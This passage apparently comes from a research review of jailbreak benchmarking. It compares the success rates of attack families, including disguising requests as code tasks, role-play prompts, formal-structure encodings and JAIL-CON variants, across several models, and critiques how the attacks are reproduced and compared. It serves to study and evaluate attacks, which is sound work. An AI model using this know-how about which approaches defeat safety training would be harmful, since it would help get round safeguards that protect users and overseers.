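The budget is 5 queries in some groups and 80 in another, so only attacks within a group are directly comparable. The query count also leaves out other computation, such as calls to an attacker model or a gradient search on an open model.

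Even with equal budgets, attacks in the same group differed, mainly on stronger models. Four attacks that disguise the request as something else, such as a coding task, had success rates between 95% and 100% on GPT-3.5. On Claude Sonnet 4, one reached 60%, another 24% and the other two 0%. Testing on weak models can therefore make a family look uniform because nearly every attempt succeeds, so a fair test needs models on which attacks succeed only some of the time.

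By contrast, three well-known role-play prompts succeeded at most 1% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, less often than plain requests. This seems to conflict with the MLCommons result, in which role-play and templates did best. However, MLCommons tested different models and keeps its prompts secret, so its templates may be less familiar to developers. The success of a role-play family depends heavily on which prompts represent it, so a fair test needs several attacks per family, chosen before anyone sees the results.

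Collecting enough attacks is difficult because researchers publish code in incompatible forms or not at all. Fang and colleagues made this much easier by building a system in which one AI agent turns a paper into a detailed plan, another writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan line by line. The process takes 28 minutes on average. Of the 30 attacks they reproduced, 22 had official code and eight were available only as papers.

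The reproduced attacks had ASRs that were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but this average understates the errors because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. The average absolute difference was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. The system also tries again to repair an attack that falls more than 10 points short, but not one that scores too high, which could raise the average. Differences of a few points between families could therefore easily come from faulty reproductions, while differences of 20 or 30 points are less likely to.

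In a 2026 ICML paper, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests and GPT-4o as the judge. Attacks that learn from the target's responses had the highest average success rate, at 60.3%, but the ranking changed with the model. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from responses succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for sampling attacks. On GPT-5.1, their success rate was only 26.8%, while sampling attacks reached 50.9%.

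The reversal on GPT-5.1 is probably due more to one method than to sampling. Two of the five sampling attacks are variants of JAIL-CON, with ASRs of 94% and 90%. The other three must average about 24%, slightly less than the attacks that learn from responses, so counting close variants separately can make a family look stronger than it is.

Grouping attacks by the form of the prompt gave equally uneven results. Attacks that put the request in a formal structure, such as code or a database query, had an average ASR of 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. There were only three such attacks, but a gap this large suggests that a family's success rate can depend as much on the model as on the attacks in it.

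The system tests every attack with the same requests, models and judge, and two of its search groups have more than five attacks. Budgets still differ because each attack uses the settings from its original paper. The system also leaves out defences and white-box attacks such as GCG. Once budgets are equal, researchers could predict each attack's results from the rest of its family and check whether that prediction is better than one based on randomly chosen attacks.
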